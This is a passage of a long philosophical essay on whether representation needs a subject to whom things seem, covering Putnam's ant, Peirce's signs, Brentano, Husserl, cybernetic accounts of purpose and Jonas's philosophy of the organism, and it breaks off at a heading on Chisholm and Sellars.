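# Does representation need someone to whom things seem? Seeming, intention and purpose in the philosophy of mind

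## Representing, intending and seeming: the question and its terms

A representation is anything that stands for something else or shows it as being some way: a portrait, a road map, a sentence, a memory of last summer. Philosophers of mind and language have long disagreed about what makes one thing a representation of another. On one old view, a thing represents something only because it seems to someone to do so, or because someone means it to. Rival views explain representation by causes, biological functions or the use that some mechanism makes of the thing, without requiring any such person.

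The American philosopher Hilary Putnam began *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant whose track in the sand happens to form a passable caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam expects most people to say, after a little thought, that the ant has not drawn Churchill. It has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and it did not intend to depict anybody.

The track still resembles Churchill's face, and there is a seeming, since any passer-by who knows the face can see the track as a picture of it. Putnam denies that likeness and seeming are enough for representation. He also thinks likeness is unnecessary, because the printed name "Winston Churchill" refers to the man without looking like him. In his view, the track doesn't represent Churchill because the ant had no intention that it should. The same line would have represented Churchill if a cleverer ant had seen him and traced it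 on purpose, whereas letters spelling his name would have represented no one if the real ant had made them by chance. But to intend a line to stand for Churchill, one must already be able to think about him, so Putnam goes on to ask how a thought can be about a man when a line in the sand, taken by itself, cannot.

Suppose the passer-by photographs the track and sends it to a friend as a picture of Churchill. The shape is the same and the ant still knows nothing of Churchill, but the passer-by intends the photograph as a picture of him. In Putnam's story, she only notices the likeness and doesn't put it to use.

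### Aboutness, intention and purpose

The ant's track lacks what philosophers call *intentionality*, the property of being about, or directed at, something. Jeff Speaks (2007) gives examples in *Intentionality*. The name "Saul Kripke" is about Saul Kripke, a belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary is about South Bend, the lines on a map of the town are about its streets and its river, and the position of the needle on a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) points out that the word "about" does not always indicate intentionality, since a cat can wander about a room without the wandering having any.

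One mark of intentionality in the relevant sense is that the object need not exist. In *Perceiving*, Roderick Chisholm (1957) illustrated this with Diogenes, the Greek philosopher who lived in a tub and went looking for an honest man. Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not have sat in his tub unless there was a tub. Chisholm was restating an idea of Franz Brentano, who held that all and only mental states have intentionality.

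The word "intentionality" is unfortunate because it suggests intending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces it to the Latin *tendere* and a picture of the mind as a bow that can point at different targets. An *intention* is much more specific. It is a commitment to doing something, or the aim with which someone does something. Intentions have intentionality, since an intention to finish an article by Friday is about finishing the article. But a belief about the weather also has intentionality, and it doesn't commit anyone to doing anything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes the connection between intentionality and intending as only peripheral. So when Putnam attributes the track's lack of intentionality to the lack of an intention, he is making a substantive claim that someone could deny, and the similarity of the words doesn't support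 it.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe introduced the topic under three headings: intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention in acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives everyday examples. A reviewer can intend to write about a book she has not yet opened. When she sits down to write, she types intentionally, with the further intention of producing an opening sentence. An intention is more than a strong desire, since she might long to write the review for years without ever deciding to do it.

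*Purpose* is the end that a behaviour, an organ or an artefact serves, whether or not anyone has that end in mind. A heart has the purpose of pumping blood, but it intends nothing, and it is not about blood in the way that a textbook diagram of the circulation is. People sometimes act intentionally with no further purpose, as when they drum their fingers on a table for no particular reason. A person can even do something intentionally without having the intention of doing it. In a case that goes back to Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisonous and carries on. On one common verdict he poisons the household intentionally, since he knows what he is doing, although he has no intention of harming them and may be sorry about it. The ant's walk very likely had a purpose, such as finding food, but that purpose did not include making a portrait.

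### What a representation carries, and where it gets it

Any representation has a vehicle and a content, which are easy to confuse. The *vehicle* is the physical thing or state, such as ink, a voltage or a pattern of neural firing. The *content* is what the representation shows or states, which may be accurate or inaccurate. The same vehicle can have different contents. The letters "gift", for example, mean a present in English and poison in German. Different vehicles can also have the same content, as when a text message and a loudspeaker announcement both report that a train is late. A vehicle need not have the features it represents, so the word "green" still means green when it is printed in black ink.

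Representations of the same thing can also differ in content. In Chisholm's example, most Americans knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman as president, but nobody knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

The possibility of inaccuracy matters as much. A map that leaves out a bridge is still a map of the town, but an inaccurate one. The ant's track cannot be inaccurate in this way, so even if the loop in the sand is longer than Churchill's nose was, the track does not misrepresent his nose.

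On the usual view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, pictures, signposts and words get their intentionality, or aboutness, from the minds that produce them. Chisholm argued that the German word *Einhorn* designates unicorns only because German speakers use it that way. He cited John Hospers's comparison of a sentence's meaning to moonlight, which the moon would not have without the sun. *Derived intentionality* is aboutness that a thing has only because of the mental states of its makers or users, a sense of "derived" familiar from John Searle's work. *Original intentionality* is aboutness that a state does not get from any other state or from an interpreter.

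One well-developed proposal for the derivation, which Speaks traces to Paul Grice, has two steps. First, what a speaker means by an utterance depends on the belief she intends to produce in her hearers by getting them to recognise that intention. Second, what an expression means in a community depends on what its speakers mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics reply that people also use language in silent thought, with no audience, and that some ordinary conversation seems to involve no such elaborate intentions.

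The two steps can also give different results for a single utterance. In his 1964 essay *The Myth of the Given*, Chisholm imagines a Frenchman with poor English who says that there are apples in the basket when he means that there are potatoes. His words are about apples because of how English speakers in general use them, but his belief is about potatoes.

These definitions leave open which things have original intentionality, and whether anything does. According to Speaks, most recent theorists locate it in thought. A state's aboutness can be original, in that it doesn't come from another state or an interpreter, and still have an explanation, such as what normally causes the state or the function it evolved to serve.

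### Two kinds of seeming

"Seems" is as ambiguous as "intentional". In *Perceiving*, Chisholm separated several uses of "appears", "looks" and "seems", and philosophers of perception still start from his distinctions.

The words have an *epistemic* use, in which they express belief or an inclination to believe. In Chisholm's example, someone who remarks that General de Gaulle seems to have been successful probably means only that she believes it or is inclined to, and "seems" hedges her claim in case she is wrong. Brogaard (2014), in *The Phenomenal Use of ‘Look’ and Perceptual Representation*, offers a test for this use: in a rational person, an epistemic seeming goes away when the evidence for it does. For example, a listener who hears a flood warning on the radio may conclude that it looks as if the family ought to evacuate. Once the station admits that the warning was a hoax, it no longer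 looks that way to her.

In the *comparative* use, to say that something looks like a pig is to compare its appearance to how pigs normally look. Putnam's beach example illustrates both the epistemic and the comparative use. A stroller who says "it looks as if somebody has drawn Churchill" is speaking epistemically, and will take it back when she learns that an ant traced the line. If she says "it looks like Churchill", she is making a comparison, and learning about the ant gives her no reason to withdraw it.

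Chisholm thought that there was also a *non-comparative* use, which simply describes how a thing appears. Hans Reichenbach had objected that "this appears white" can only compare the present object with objects seen before. Chisholm granted that a speaker who wants to tell others how something appears to her must relate it to things they know, but he denied that the appearing itself consists in such a relation. He argued that it is informative to say that white things normally appear white, and that it would not be if "appears white" only meant "appears as white things normally do". But some philosophers deny that "looks" has any use reserved for reporting experience, and Brogaard names Michael Thau, Alex Byrne and Mike Martin among them.

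The Müller-Lyer illusion shows why anyone wanted the extra use. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes the figure as two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads that point inward and the other with arrowheads that point outward. One line looks longer. A person who has just measured both lines does not believe that they differ and is not inclined to believe it. If she had to cut a piece of wood to match either line, she would cut the same length for both. Yet the lines still look unequal to her. By Brogaard's test this seeming is not epistemic, because it persists even though she has all the contrary evidence she could want.

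She still has a *phenomenal seeming*, a conscious state in which things appear some way to a subject. There is something it is like to be in such a state. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consciousness and intentionality used falling to illustrate the difference between conscious states and other states. Nothing seems any way to a leaf when it falls from a branch. A person's fall is not a conscious state either, but the person's feeling of falling is.

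A system has a *representational seeming* when it is disposed to judge or act as if things were some way, whether or not it feels anything. Smithsonian Magazine's *Are Optical Illusions Cultural?* describes a computer model of human object recognition that misjudged the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure, as many people do. That error is enough for a representational seeming, but it leaves open whether the model felt anything.

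The two kinds of seeming usually occur together, which is why one word covers both. The woman with the ruler shows that how things look to someone can differ from what she believes, but her case does not prove that the look is more than a disposition of some part of her. Although she as a whole has no disposition to treat the lines as unequal, one could hold that her visual system has one and that her knowledge overrules it. Some philosophers also doubt that "phenomenal" picks out a distinct kind of state at all.

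### Three questions in one

Whether representation needs someone to whom things seem is more than one question, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

*Does a thing represent something only if someone or something takes it to do so?* Suppose a car is in a locked garage with its tank a quarter full and its fuel gauge needle at a quarter, and nobody is looking. Someone who thinks the needle still represents the fuel might appeal to the engineers who designed it to, or only to the float and wire that connect it to the tank. Someone else will hold that the needle is just a piece of metal at an angle until a driver reads it.

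*Must the taker be conscious?* People in dreamless sleep sense and adjust the position of their limbs, presumably without any experience of doing so. A sleeper whose arm is hanging off the bed, for example, draws it back in. Some state of her nervous system varies with where the arm is, and other parts of the system act on that state. If the state represents the arm, then whatever takes it as a representation is either a mechanism or a person to whom nothing seems any way at that moment. Alternatively, one could conclude that "represents" is only a convenient word here, and that real representation begins when she wakes up and feels where her arm is.

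*Do purpose and intention need either a taker or consciousness?* A man unlocks his office door, as he does every morning, while rehearsing a difficult phone call. The key has a purpose, though nothing seems any way to a key. He also has a purpose in turning it, to get inside. We would naturally say that he intended to unlock the door, and he would agree if asked. But his mind was on the call, and it may not have seemed to him at the time that he was intending anything.

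## 1867 to 1913: Peirce and Brentano on whether signs and thoughts need a subject

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that representation always involves three things. A sign stands for an object by producing an *interpretant*, which is roughly an understanding of the sign. *On a New List of Categories* introduced the word in 1867 with the example of looking up *homme* in a French dictionary. The word "man" appears opposite it and represents *homme* as standing for the same creature that "man" itself stands for. "Man" thus acts as an interpreter, who tells us that a foreigner is saying what he himself says. One of Peirce's first interpretants was therefore a printed word, but a few lines later he gives the example of a weathercock, which represents the wind's direction "to the conception of him who understands it".

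### Smoke with and without an observer

Suppose a walker sees smoke behind a hill and thinks there is a fire. The smoke is the sign, the fire is its object, and her thought is the interpretant. On the interpretation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, the fire determines the sign by setting conditions that anything must meet to be a sign of it. The smoke determines the interpretant by drawing her attention to the physical connection between smoke and fire. If she then phones the fire brigade, her words are another sign of the same fire, and the dispatcher's understanding of them is another interpretant.

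Smoke can also have an effect that suits the fire when there is no walker to see it. In some fire-prone landscapes, seeds lie in the soil for years and germinate when chemicals from smoke reach them. This is a good time to sprout because the fire that produced the smoke has cleared the ground. If the sprouting counts as an interpretant, the smoke is a sign of fire even though nothing seems any way to a seed.

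The same smoke also blackens a rock, but it would be odd to call the soot an interpretation of anything. Anyone who drops the person from Peirce's account therefore needs another way to tell interpretants from other effects. One of Peirce's two suggestions was that the relation between sign, object and interpretant is irreducibly three-place, so a fire causing smoke and the smoke causing soot do not together make a sign. But he gave no clear test for this, and a sceptic could describe the seed's sprouting as one more link in a chain of causes.

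Peirce's other suggestion, from a draft of about 1906, is more useful here. He wrote that a sign, in accomplishing "some end", has more or less the effect that its object might have had in other circumstances. The sprouting serves the plant's reproduction, whereas the soot serves no end. This suggestion replaces the person with a purpose, much as later theories do when they replace the interpretant with a mechanism that uses the representation.

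### How "somebody" got into the definition

Marty (1997) collected dozens of Peirce's definitions of a sign, only some of which mention a mind or person. In 1873 Peirce wrote that a sign stands for something "to a mind". On this view, a weathercock that turns with the wind is fit to become a sign, but it isn't one until someone uses it as one. His best-known definition, from about 1897, is that a sign is "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". In the *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994), this definition follows a passage about the signs used by "a scientific intelligence", so the topic already included someone who uses signs.

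In a 1902 application for a Carnegie grant, Peirce defined A as a sign of C if A brings some B into the same sort of correspondence with C as A itself has. He said this definition referred to human thought no more than the definition of a line as the path of a particle does. Around the same time, he imagined a sunflower that, by turning towards the sun, became fully able to produce another sunflower that turned in just the same way and had the same power of reproduction. He thought the first sunflower would represent the sun. He proposed to call it a "representamen" and to keep "sign" for cases with a mental interpretant.

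On 5 December 1908 he told the mathematician Philip Jourdain that he had generalised his idea of a sign so far that he despaired of making anybody comprehend it. He would therefore limit it to things that affect the mind of an interpreter. On 23 December he wrote to Victoria Welby, an English writer on meaning with whom he had corresponded for years. He defined the interpretant as an effect "upon a person", and then explained that these words were "a sop to Cerberus", because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. (Cerberus is the dog that guards the underworld, and in Virgil's *Aeneid* the Sibyl gets past him by throwing him a drugged cake.)

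The letter to Welby is good evidence that Peirce did not consider a person part of the definition of a sign, but weaker evidence that he thought there were signs without minds. In 1902 he wrote in a dictionary entry that "intelligent consciousness must enter into the series" of interpretants, but in a manuscript that consciousness did not seem essential to understanding a sign. Two months after the letter, he told William James that a sign determines "some actual or potential Mind". His sunflower example was hypothetical, and he added that thought was the chief mode of representation, if not the only one.

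### Where interpretation stops

If every interpretant is itself a sign, it needs an interpretant of its own, which needs another. If the series stopped, nothing would interpret its last member, so that member would not be a sign. Since interpretants are assumed to be signs, it would not be an interpretant either. The sign before it would then have no interpretant, so it would not be a sign, and the same would follow for every earlier member, back to the smoke.

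In the 1860s Peirce accepted an endless series. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this fitted his campaign against Descartes, in which he denied that there are "intuitions", thoughts not determined by any earlier thought of the same object. He later looked for less demanding answers, and in 1902 he wrote that the interpretant need not exist, provided that it could come to exist. Hookway (2011) explains in *The Pragmatic Maxim and the Proof of Pragmatism (3)* that for Peirce even a sign no one has ever noticed has a potential interpretant, because it is fit to be interpreted in a particular way. The fuel gauge in the locked garage would then be a sign even while nobody is looking at it.

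By 1904 Peirce also allowed interpretants that are not signs. When an officer orders soldiers to ground arms, the interpretant is the muskets hitting the ground, which needs no interpretation. But a single action can't be the whole meaning of a general concept such as hardness, because the concept applies to any number of cases, and a verbal definition would itself need interpreting. In 1907 Peirce proposed that the series of interpretants ends in a change of habit. Someone who learns that a stone is hard might stop trying to cut it with a knife, and would do the same with other stones she took to be hard. A habit is general, like a concept, but it is not another sign. Hookway objects that Peirce considered conceptions, desires, expectations and habits as candidates without giving any reason to think the list was complete, and did little to explain why a concept must have an interpretant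 that needs no further interpreting.

Peirce's "final interpretant" is the interpretation that people would settle on if they inquired for long enough. It gives the series of interpretants an ideal end, which no actual interpreter has to reach.

Peirce ended the series with a change of habit, which he described as a change in a person's tendencies to act. He stopped there because a habit is general and isn't a sign, and this reason doesn't depend on how anything seems to the person. A conscious grasp of the meaning might seem a more natural end, since the walker doesn't seem to need to interpret her own thought that there is a fire. But soldiers can obey mechanically, and a habit can persist while its owner is thinking about something else. Peirce's three-place account therefore supports the claim that a sign must be able to have a certain kind of effect. It would support the need for a subject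 only if nothing but a subject could undergo such an effect, which he never established.

### Brentano's secondary object

Franz Brentano started from the mind instead of from signs. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) he tried to say what distinguishes mental phenomena, such as hearing, judging and loving, from physical phenomena, by which he meant sounds, colours and the like. One of his answers was that every mental phenomenon has an object. Someone who hears, for example, always hears something.

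Another answer was that we know our mental phenomena through inner perception. Brentano distinguished this from inner observation, in which one mental act examines another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano*. If someone tries to observe her own anger, it disappears. Inner perception involves no separate act. When she sees a tree, she is also incidentally aware that she is seeing it and not touching it. The tree is the *primary object* of her seeing, and the seeing is its own *secondary object*.

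Brentano needed the secondary object to answer an argument that some mental states must be unconscious:

1. A man hears a tone. His hearing is a mental phenomenon, and the tone is its object.
2. If there are no unconscious mental phenomena, he must be aware of his hearing.
3. This awareness is itself a mental phenomenon, so he must be aware of it too, by a further act, and so on.
4. But nobody performs infinitely many mental acts every time he hears a tone.
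5. So the series must include an act of which he is not aware.

Brentano rejected the third step. He held that hearing the tone and being aware of hearing it are "one single mental phenomenon", which we divide in thought because it has two objects. There is therefore no second act to be followed by a third. He also argued that if awareness of the hearing were a separate act directed at the hearing of the tone, the hearer would have the tone before his mind twice, once in each act, and he doesn't.

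Critics have replied that the regress returns inside the single act. The hearing now includes an awareness of itself, and if the man must also be aware of that awareness, it seems to need a third object. A review of Mark Textor's *Brentano's Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports Textor's answer that the awareness is of the hearing together with whatever else is going on in the mind at the time. Brentano wrote that the accompanying consciousness is of "the whole mental act in which the sound is presented", including that consciousness. No third object is needed if an awareness can be among the things it is aware of. Peirce thought something like this was possible. In about 1903 he compared consciousness to a map of a country that also represents itself, though he attributed such self-representation only to the "more perfect forms" of knowledge.

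Even if the reply succeeds, it defeats only one argument for unconscious mental states, and such states might still exist. Brentano therefore also answered people who inferred unconscious states from their supposed causes or effects, and people who thought that awareness of a mental state could fade to nothing while the state remained. Against the last group, he held that a person's awareness of a mental act is exactly as intense as the appearance of its object. If she hears a clock ticking very faintly, her awareness of hearing it is equally faint. She may say afterwards that she heard it unconsciously, but on his view she heard it consciously at a low intensity.

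The equality is hard to accept without argument. Someone absorbed in the story of a film with a loud soundtrack may be barely aware that she is hearing anything. Anyone who believes in unconscious hearing will deny that the two intensities have to match. Edmund Husserl, who had studied with Brentano, was also unconvinced that inner perception accompanies every mental act, and set the idea aside because he found no support for it in experience.

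Brentano held that only mental phenomena have intentionality and that all mental phenomena are conscious. Together these claims entail that everything with intentionality is conscious, but his reply to the regress supports only the second. He defended the first by contrasting mental acts with such things as sounds and colours. It is plausible enough that a sound is not about anything, but the contrast doesn't settle whether a state of a sleeper's nervous system can be about the position of her arm. Even if Brentano declined to call such a state mental, that would not show that it represents nothing. Recent theories that derive all aboutness from conscious experience need some further argument here.

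It is also unclear whether Brentano's account requires a subject in addition to the mental act, since the act is already directed at itself. Chisholm, in *Brentano on "unconscious consciousness"*, took the theory to imply that every mental state includes awareness of the subject whose state it is. On that reading, hearing a tone involves some awareness of oneself as well as of the hearing.

### Husserl on pictures

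Husserl applied the idea of a directed consciousness to pictures. In the *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901) he argued that likeness, however close, does not make one thing a picture of another. A thing becomes an image only for a consciousness that sees something else in it. His lectures of 1904–1905 distinguished three things that we tend to treat as one when we look at, say, a photograph of a child: the paper, the small grey child who appears in it, and the real child, who is neither that small nor grey. In *Ideas* (1913) he made a similar analysis of Dürer's engraving *Knight, Death and the Devil*, distinguishing the printed sheet, the little colourless figures that appear in its lines, and the flesh-and-blood knight they depict.

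The small grey child that viewers see in the photograph plausibly needs a conscious subject, since without viewers there is only paper with darker and lighter patches. But that doesn't mean the photograph stops being a photograph of the child when it is in a closed drawer, because light from her produced it and someone took it to have a picture of her. Seeing something in a surface is also not enough to make the surface depict that thing, if Putnam is right that an ant's track can look like Churchill without depicting him. A passer-by who sees Churchill in the track already has an image in Husserl's sense.

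Husserl also had a reason not to extend the account from pictures to perception. A viewer must already be conscious of the paper to take it as an image. If being conscious of a thing always meant taking something else as an image of it, she would need a second image to be conscious of the paper, a third to be conscious of the second, and so on, and she would never see the photograph. The same regress arises for thoughts. If a thought were about the child only because someone took it to be, that taking would be another thought, which someone would in turn have to take to be about something.

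## 1943 to 1966: purpose in machines and organisms

Peirce had suggested that a sign's effect serves "some end". That helps to remove the person from his account only if something can have or serve an end without a person having it in mind. The best-known attempt to define purpose this way came out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device used tracking data to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote a seven-page essay about purpose in general, which became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

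### A torpedo's goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) count any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings as behaviour. They classify behaviour by comparing what goes into the thing with what comes out, and deliberately ignore what is inside it. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For example, a torpedo that hits a ship ends up in the same place as the ship at the same time.

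The definition does not make every machine purposeful. People build roulette wheels to behave at random. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at nothing in particular.

Purposeful behaviour can occur with or without feedback. In negative feedback, signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is going on, reducing the difference between the present state and the goal. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any such correction. The essay also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to imply that the snake's strike is not purposeful. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that a signal from the frog starts the strike, but no further signal guides it.

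Finally, behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

Suppose a torpedo is heading 10 degrees east of north, and the noise of a ship's propellers reaches it from 40 degrees east of north. The error is the direction of the noise minus the torpedo's heading, which is 30 degrees. The steering turns the torpedo to bring the error to zero. If each correction removes half the error, and the ship is so far away that its direction hardly changes, the torpedo turns by 15 degrees, then by 7.5, then by 3.75. If the ship moves and the noise now comes from 50 degrees, the error grows by 10 degrees and the torpedo turns further.

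More generally, if each correction is *g* times the error, the remaining error is (1 − *g*) times the previous one. When *g* is 1.5, the torpedo overshoots by 15 degrees, then by 7.5 degrees the other way, and gradually settles. When *g* is 2.5, it overshoots by 45 degrees and then by 67.5, and the swings keep growing. The error shrinks only if *g* is between 0 and 2. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, her hand swings more and more widely as it nears her mouth, and the water spills. They conjectured that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

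The definition doesn't mention how things seem to the torpedo. The torpedo is disposed to act as if there were a ship at 40 degrees, so it has a representational seeming, but the ship need not sound any way to it. According to the essay, the concept of purpose is based on our awareness of voluntary activity. When we lift a glass, we select the purpose and the muscles follow. But this describes how people came by the concept, and awareness is not one of the conditions for having a purpose.

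The words "may be interpreted" are more troublesome, because if the torpedo had a goal only because someone could interpret it as having one, the definition would depend on an interpreter, much as the fuel gauge in the garage might need a driver. The essay insists that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation, and it calls target-seeking torpedoes "intrinsically purposeful". But it concedes that the definition is rather vague and gives no rule for telling a correct interpretation from a merely possible one.

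### Missing pins and noisy decoys

The philosopher Richard Taylor exploited this vagueness in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). He pointed out that a motionless object "behaves", by the essay's definition, if other things are moving around it. Nahas describes two of his other cases. In one, someone adds a weight to a roulette wheel so that it tends to stop in one position, and the wheel then counts as purposeful. In the other, a clock happens to break down at midnight on 1 January. It too seems to have had a goal, because it has reached a final condition with a definite correlation to an event.

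Requiring feedback would exclude the clock, since nothing in its mechanism responds to the time remaining until midnight. The wheel is harder to exclude, because when someone turns it away from its resting position, the weight pulls it back, and this looks like error correction to an observer who records only inputs and outputs. A thermostat is different because one part of it responds to the temperature and switches on a separate source of heat. But the observer would have to look inside to tell the difference, which the essay's method rules out.

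The definition also has trouble with goals that do not exist, because it relates the behaving thing to another object or event, and feedback requires signals from the goal. Nahas traces the problem back to Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher whom Wiener knew, who had proposed a similar account of purpose decades earlier. In Perry's example, a person hunts for a pin. She can do this even when there is no pin, in which case no pin sends her signals or stands in any spatial relation to her hunting. Perry concluded that the pin was only a hypothetical match for her behaviour, like a key that was never made but would fit an actual lock. But then something about her must determine that she is looking for a pin, and Perry never said clearly what.

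The same behaviour can also fit several goals that do exist. In the autumn of 1943, Allied ships began towing noise-makers to draw off German torpedoes that steered towards the sound of propellers. Suppose that a torpedo follows the noise-maker and blows it up. Its goal may have been to hit the ship, in which case it failed, or to reach the loudest noise, in which case it succeeded. Its movements fit either goal. The crew that fired it would call it a failure because they wanted to sink the ship, but that was their purpose and may not have been the torpedo's. Taylor suspected that nobody could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes like the crew's.

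Later that year Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that there was little in the essay to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". They held that a purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act", whatever the structure of the thing that acts. In a passage that *The Things We Do* quotes, they imagine a car chasing a man down a road. They saw no important difference between a human driver and a set of mechanical controls for the analysis of the car's behaviour. Nahas notes that they revised their classification to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, and counted both the weighted roulette wheel and a compass needle as examples.

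So they accepted Taylor's odd consequence and gave up the claim that purposeful things must supply their own energy. The car is a better argument. The man in the road has every reason to run, whoever or whatever is driving. But this shows only that behaviour can be good evidence of a purpose, just as a cough can be good evidence of a cold without being what a cold consists in. The example also assumes a goal that any reader will recognise, because people do sometimes try to run each other over, and it does not help with the torpedo and the noise-maker.

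Taylor explained purposeful behaviour by an agent's desire for something and belief that the behaviour would help bring it about. He did not require the agent to be conscious of either. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him even though he had not thought about the chair, and Taylor said much the same about desire. On his view, a purpose requires a mind, but nothing has to seem any way to the agent at the time, so the two sides were closer on seeming than their dispute suggests.

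### Jonas on having something to lose

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that the cyberneticians' account of purpose left out the one who has the purpose. He had begun to think about life while serving as a soldier in the Second World War. *Hans Jonas’ Philosophy of the Organism* quotes a letter from the front in which he told his wife that freedom was the "guiding concept" for interpreting life. He published a critique of cybernetics in the early 1950s and included it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966).

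According to Jonas, the cybernetic account confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out. He imagines a human pilot who steers a torpedo towards a ship. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is her instrument. Engineers then replace her with a regulator that responds to the same signals and moves the same rudder. Jonas sees no reason to think the purpose has passed to the regulator, or to the torpedo as a whole, rather than remaining with the people who wanted to sink the ship.

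Rosenblueth and Wiener had used almost the same substitution, with a car, to argue that the driver makes no difference. The two examples are compatible if "purpose" means a pattern of behaviour in theirs and somebody's end in Jonas's. Jonas's example shows that a torpedo can home in on a ship entirely for someone else's end, but not that anything people make for their own ends must lack ends of its own. A farmer may breed a dog to herd sheep, but the dog still has ends of its own, such as getting food. Jonas therefore needed to explain what the dog has that the torpedo lacks.

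Jonas answered that an organism's existence depends on what it does. A living thing keeps its form while constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings. It doesn't depend on any particular batch of matter, but it must keep finding more or it dies. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". A thermostat can sit unused for years and still be a thermostat, and a torpedo destroys itself in doing its job. Neither has any stake in the temperature of a room or the fate of a ship. Jonas thought that food and danger could matter to a bacterium because it can die and its own activity keeps it alive.

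Self-maintenance alone looks like too weak a test for having ends. A candle flame maintains itself by melting the wax that feeds it and drawing in the air it needs, but few people would say that it has ends. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio set a stricter condition in *Biological Autonomy* (2015). In their account an organism, unlike a flame, contains several structures that channel its processes and depend on one another for their upkeep. A cell's membrane, for example, holds in the enzymes that help to rebuild the membrane.

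Survival also seems too narrow an end. Pacific salmon stop feeding, swim up rivers, spawn and die, which would be a mistake if their only end were to go on existing. Nahas proposes instead that an agent pursues a way of life, made up of many goal-directed activities that fit together over its life cycle. This fits the salmon better, although it ties having ends less closely to having one's existence at stake. Other philosophers use natural selection to explain the ends of organisms and their parts.

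### What matters to a bacterium

Jonas's argument found a new audience through biology. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as *autopoietic*, or self-producing, because a cell's chemical network makes the components that keep it going. They said then that living systems had no purpose, but Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) combined autopoiesis with Jonas's philosophy and concluded that organisms really do have natural purposes. Immanuel Kant had held that we must think of organisms as purposive, because each part is both a means and an end for the others, but that we cannot know that nature itself contains purposes. Weber and Varela thought that, after two centuries, biology could "move beyond" this unstable position.

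Their article brought Jonas's ideas into the *enactive* account of mind, which Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch had introduced in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). On this account, an organism's activity makes its surroundings meaningful to it. The usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Thompson explains in *Mind in Life* (2007) that the sugar is in the water whether or not any bacterium is there, but that it is food only for something with the right metabolism. Enactivists therefore say that sugar matters to the bacterium from its own point of view.

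Ezequiel Di Paolo objected in 2005 that a cell either keeps producing itself or doesn't, so self-production alone can't explain why one situation is better than another for a living cell. For one situation to be better, he argued, the organism must also register when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and act to reverse the drift. This is something like the torpedo's error correction, except that the organism's own continued existence sets the standard instead of an engineer.

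"Point of view" could mean three things here. The first is a standard by which things go well or badly for the organism. The second is a representational seeming, a disposition to act as if things were going well or badly. The third is a phenomenal seeming, which would require that there is something it is like to be a bacterium near sugar.

Even a single cell can be disposed to act in ways that fail the standard of what is good for it. The biochemist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise. Such a chemical does the bacterium no good, but the bacterium acts as if it did. We can call this a mistake because the behaviour fails to meet a standard, without supposing that the bacterium feels anything. The enactive argument from metabolism supports a point of view in the sense of a standard, and with Di Paolo's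 addition it also supports something like a representational seeming.

Jonas also attributed some degree of awareness, perhaps an infinitesimal one, to every organism. He held that "life can only be known by life". In his view, a disembodied mathematician who knew all the laws of physics would see molecules coming together and dispersing, and would have no reason to single out the organism as a thing with ends. We can recognise its ends because we are living bodies and know need from our own experience. But this is a claim about how we recognise purposes. Even if it is true, a thing that is not conscious might have ends that only a conscious observer could recognise. Thompson, who adopted much of Jonas's account, thought it unlikely that the simplest living things have a phenomenal first-person perspective.

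Even people can need something without feeling the need. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide building up in the blood, and only weakly on a lack of oxygen. A pilot whose oxygen supply fails at high altitude may therefore feel perfectly well, or even unusually cheerful, until she loses consciousness, though her life is at stake the whole time.

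## 1956 to 1992: borrowed and original meaning, from Sellars to Dennett

Human speech looks like a stronger case for the view that representation needs a subject. Sounds and ink marks have no needs, and they seem to be about things only because people have thoughts to express. In 1956 the American philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Wilfrid Sellars argued about this in letters, which they published two years later.

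### Thought first or speech first

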